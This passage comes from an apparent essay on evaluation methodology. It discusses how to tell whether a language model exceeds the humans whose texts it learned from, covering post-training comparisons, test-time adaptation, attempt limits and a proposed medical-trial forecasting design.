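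Researchers can instead give two models the same post-training and compare them to see how much of an ability comes from that training. Talkie and its modern twin were both trained on 100,000 records of software agents at work. According to the model card *talkie-1930-coder*, talkie then completed 4.48% of 446 real programming tasks and the twin 5.75%, a difference within the margins of error. This suggests that nearly all of talkie's ability came from the records rather than from the pre-1931 books it had read, because the twin did little better despite having read plenty of code on the web.

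A third option is to let every model get used to the task before the test. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), post-trained models scored about 27 points higher on average than their base models. Most of that advantage disappeared once the base models were equally familiar with the task. Models that had learned from a stronger model's answers kept some of the advantage, so post-training sometimes adds real ability.

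*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how much help a model gets by the length, in bits, of the program needed to make it perform well at a task. The researchers found that pretraining makes strong performance possible, and that post-training makes the necessary program much shorter. Post-training also raised one model's score on a mathematics test from 58.4% to 82.8%, though the post-training data included practice problems for that test. An attainment claim could therefore include in M a limit on how many bits of adaptation the model may receive.

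Pooled knowledge affects P more than it affects the model's score. *Vintage Large Language Models* points out that a model could train on all the Western and Chinese texts of some early century, although no scholar of the time knew both. If it solved a problem by combining them, it would surpass every individual writer without necessarily reasoning better than any of them. To separate the effect of wider knowledge from that of better reasoning, researchers could train one model on each tradition and a third on both. If the producers are alive, researchers can also let them look things up, or have specialists from different fields answer together.

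Scores also depend on how much time and how many attempts the person and the model get. A person usually gets one attempt and a few minutes, whereas a model may get 100 attempts or write thousands of tokens of reasoning. Researchers can fix these limits in advance or report how the score changes as the limits increase. If a model needs 100 attempts and a person has to pick out the right answer, that person's judgement is part of the system being tested.

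Researchers can control most of these at once by using a recent cutoff, because the writers are still alive and nobody yet knows the answers. Suppose researchers train a model only on text up to the end of 2025 and choose 400 medical trials that have not yet reported results. For each trial, the model gets one attempt to say which of two treatments will do better, with up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Fifty doctors whose papers are in the training text answer the same questions with the same background information.

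If the median doctor is right 60% of the time and the model 66%, and the model's margin of error is about five points, that would be fairly good evidence that the model isn't limited to the median doctor's accuracy. It would be weak evidence about how the model compares with the best doctor, because even if all 50 doctors were equally skilled, the luckiest would score about 65% on this many questions. To test this, the researchers would have to identify the best doctor on half of the trials and compare that doctor with the model on the other half.
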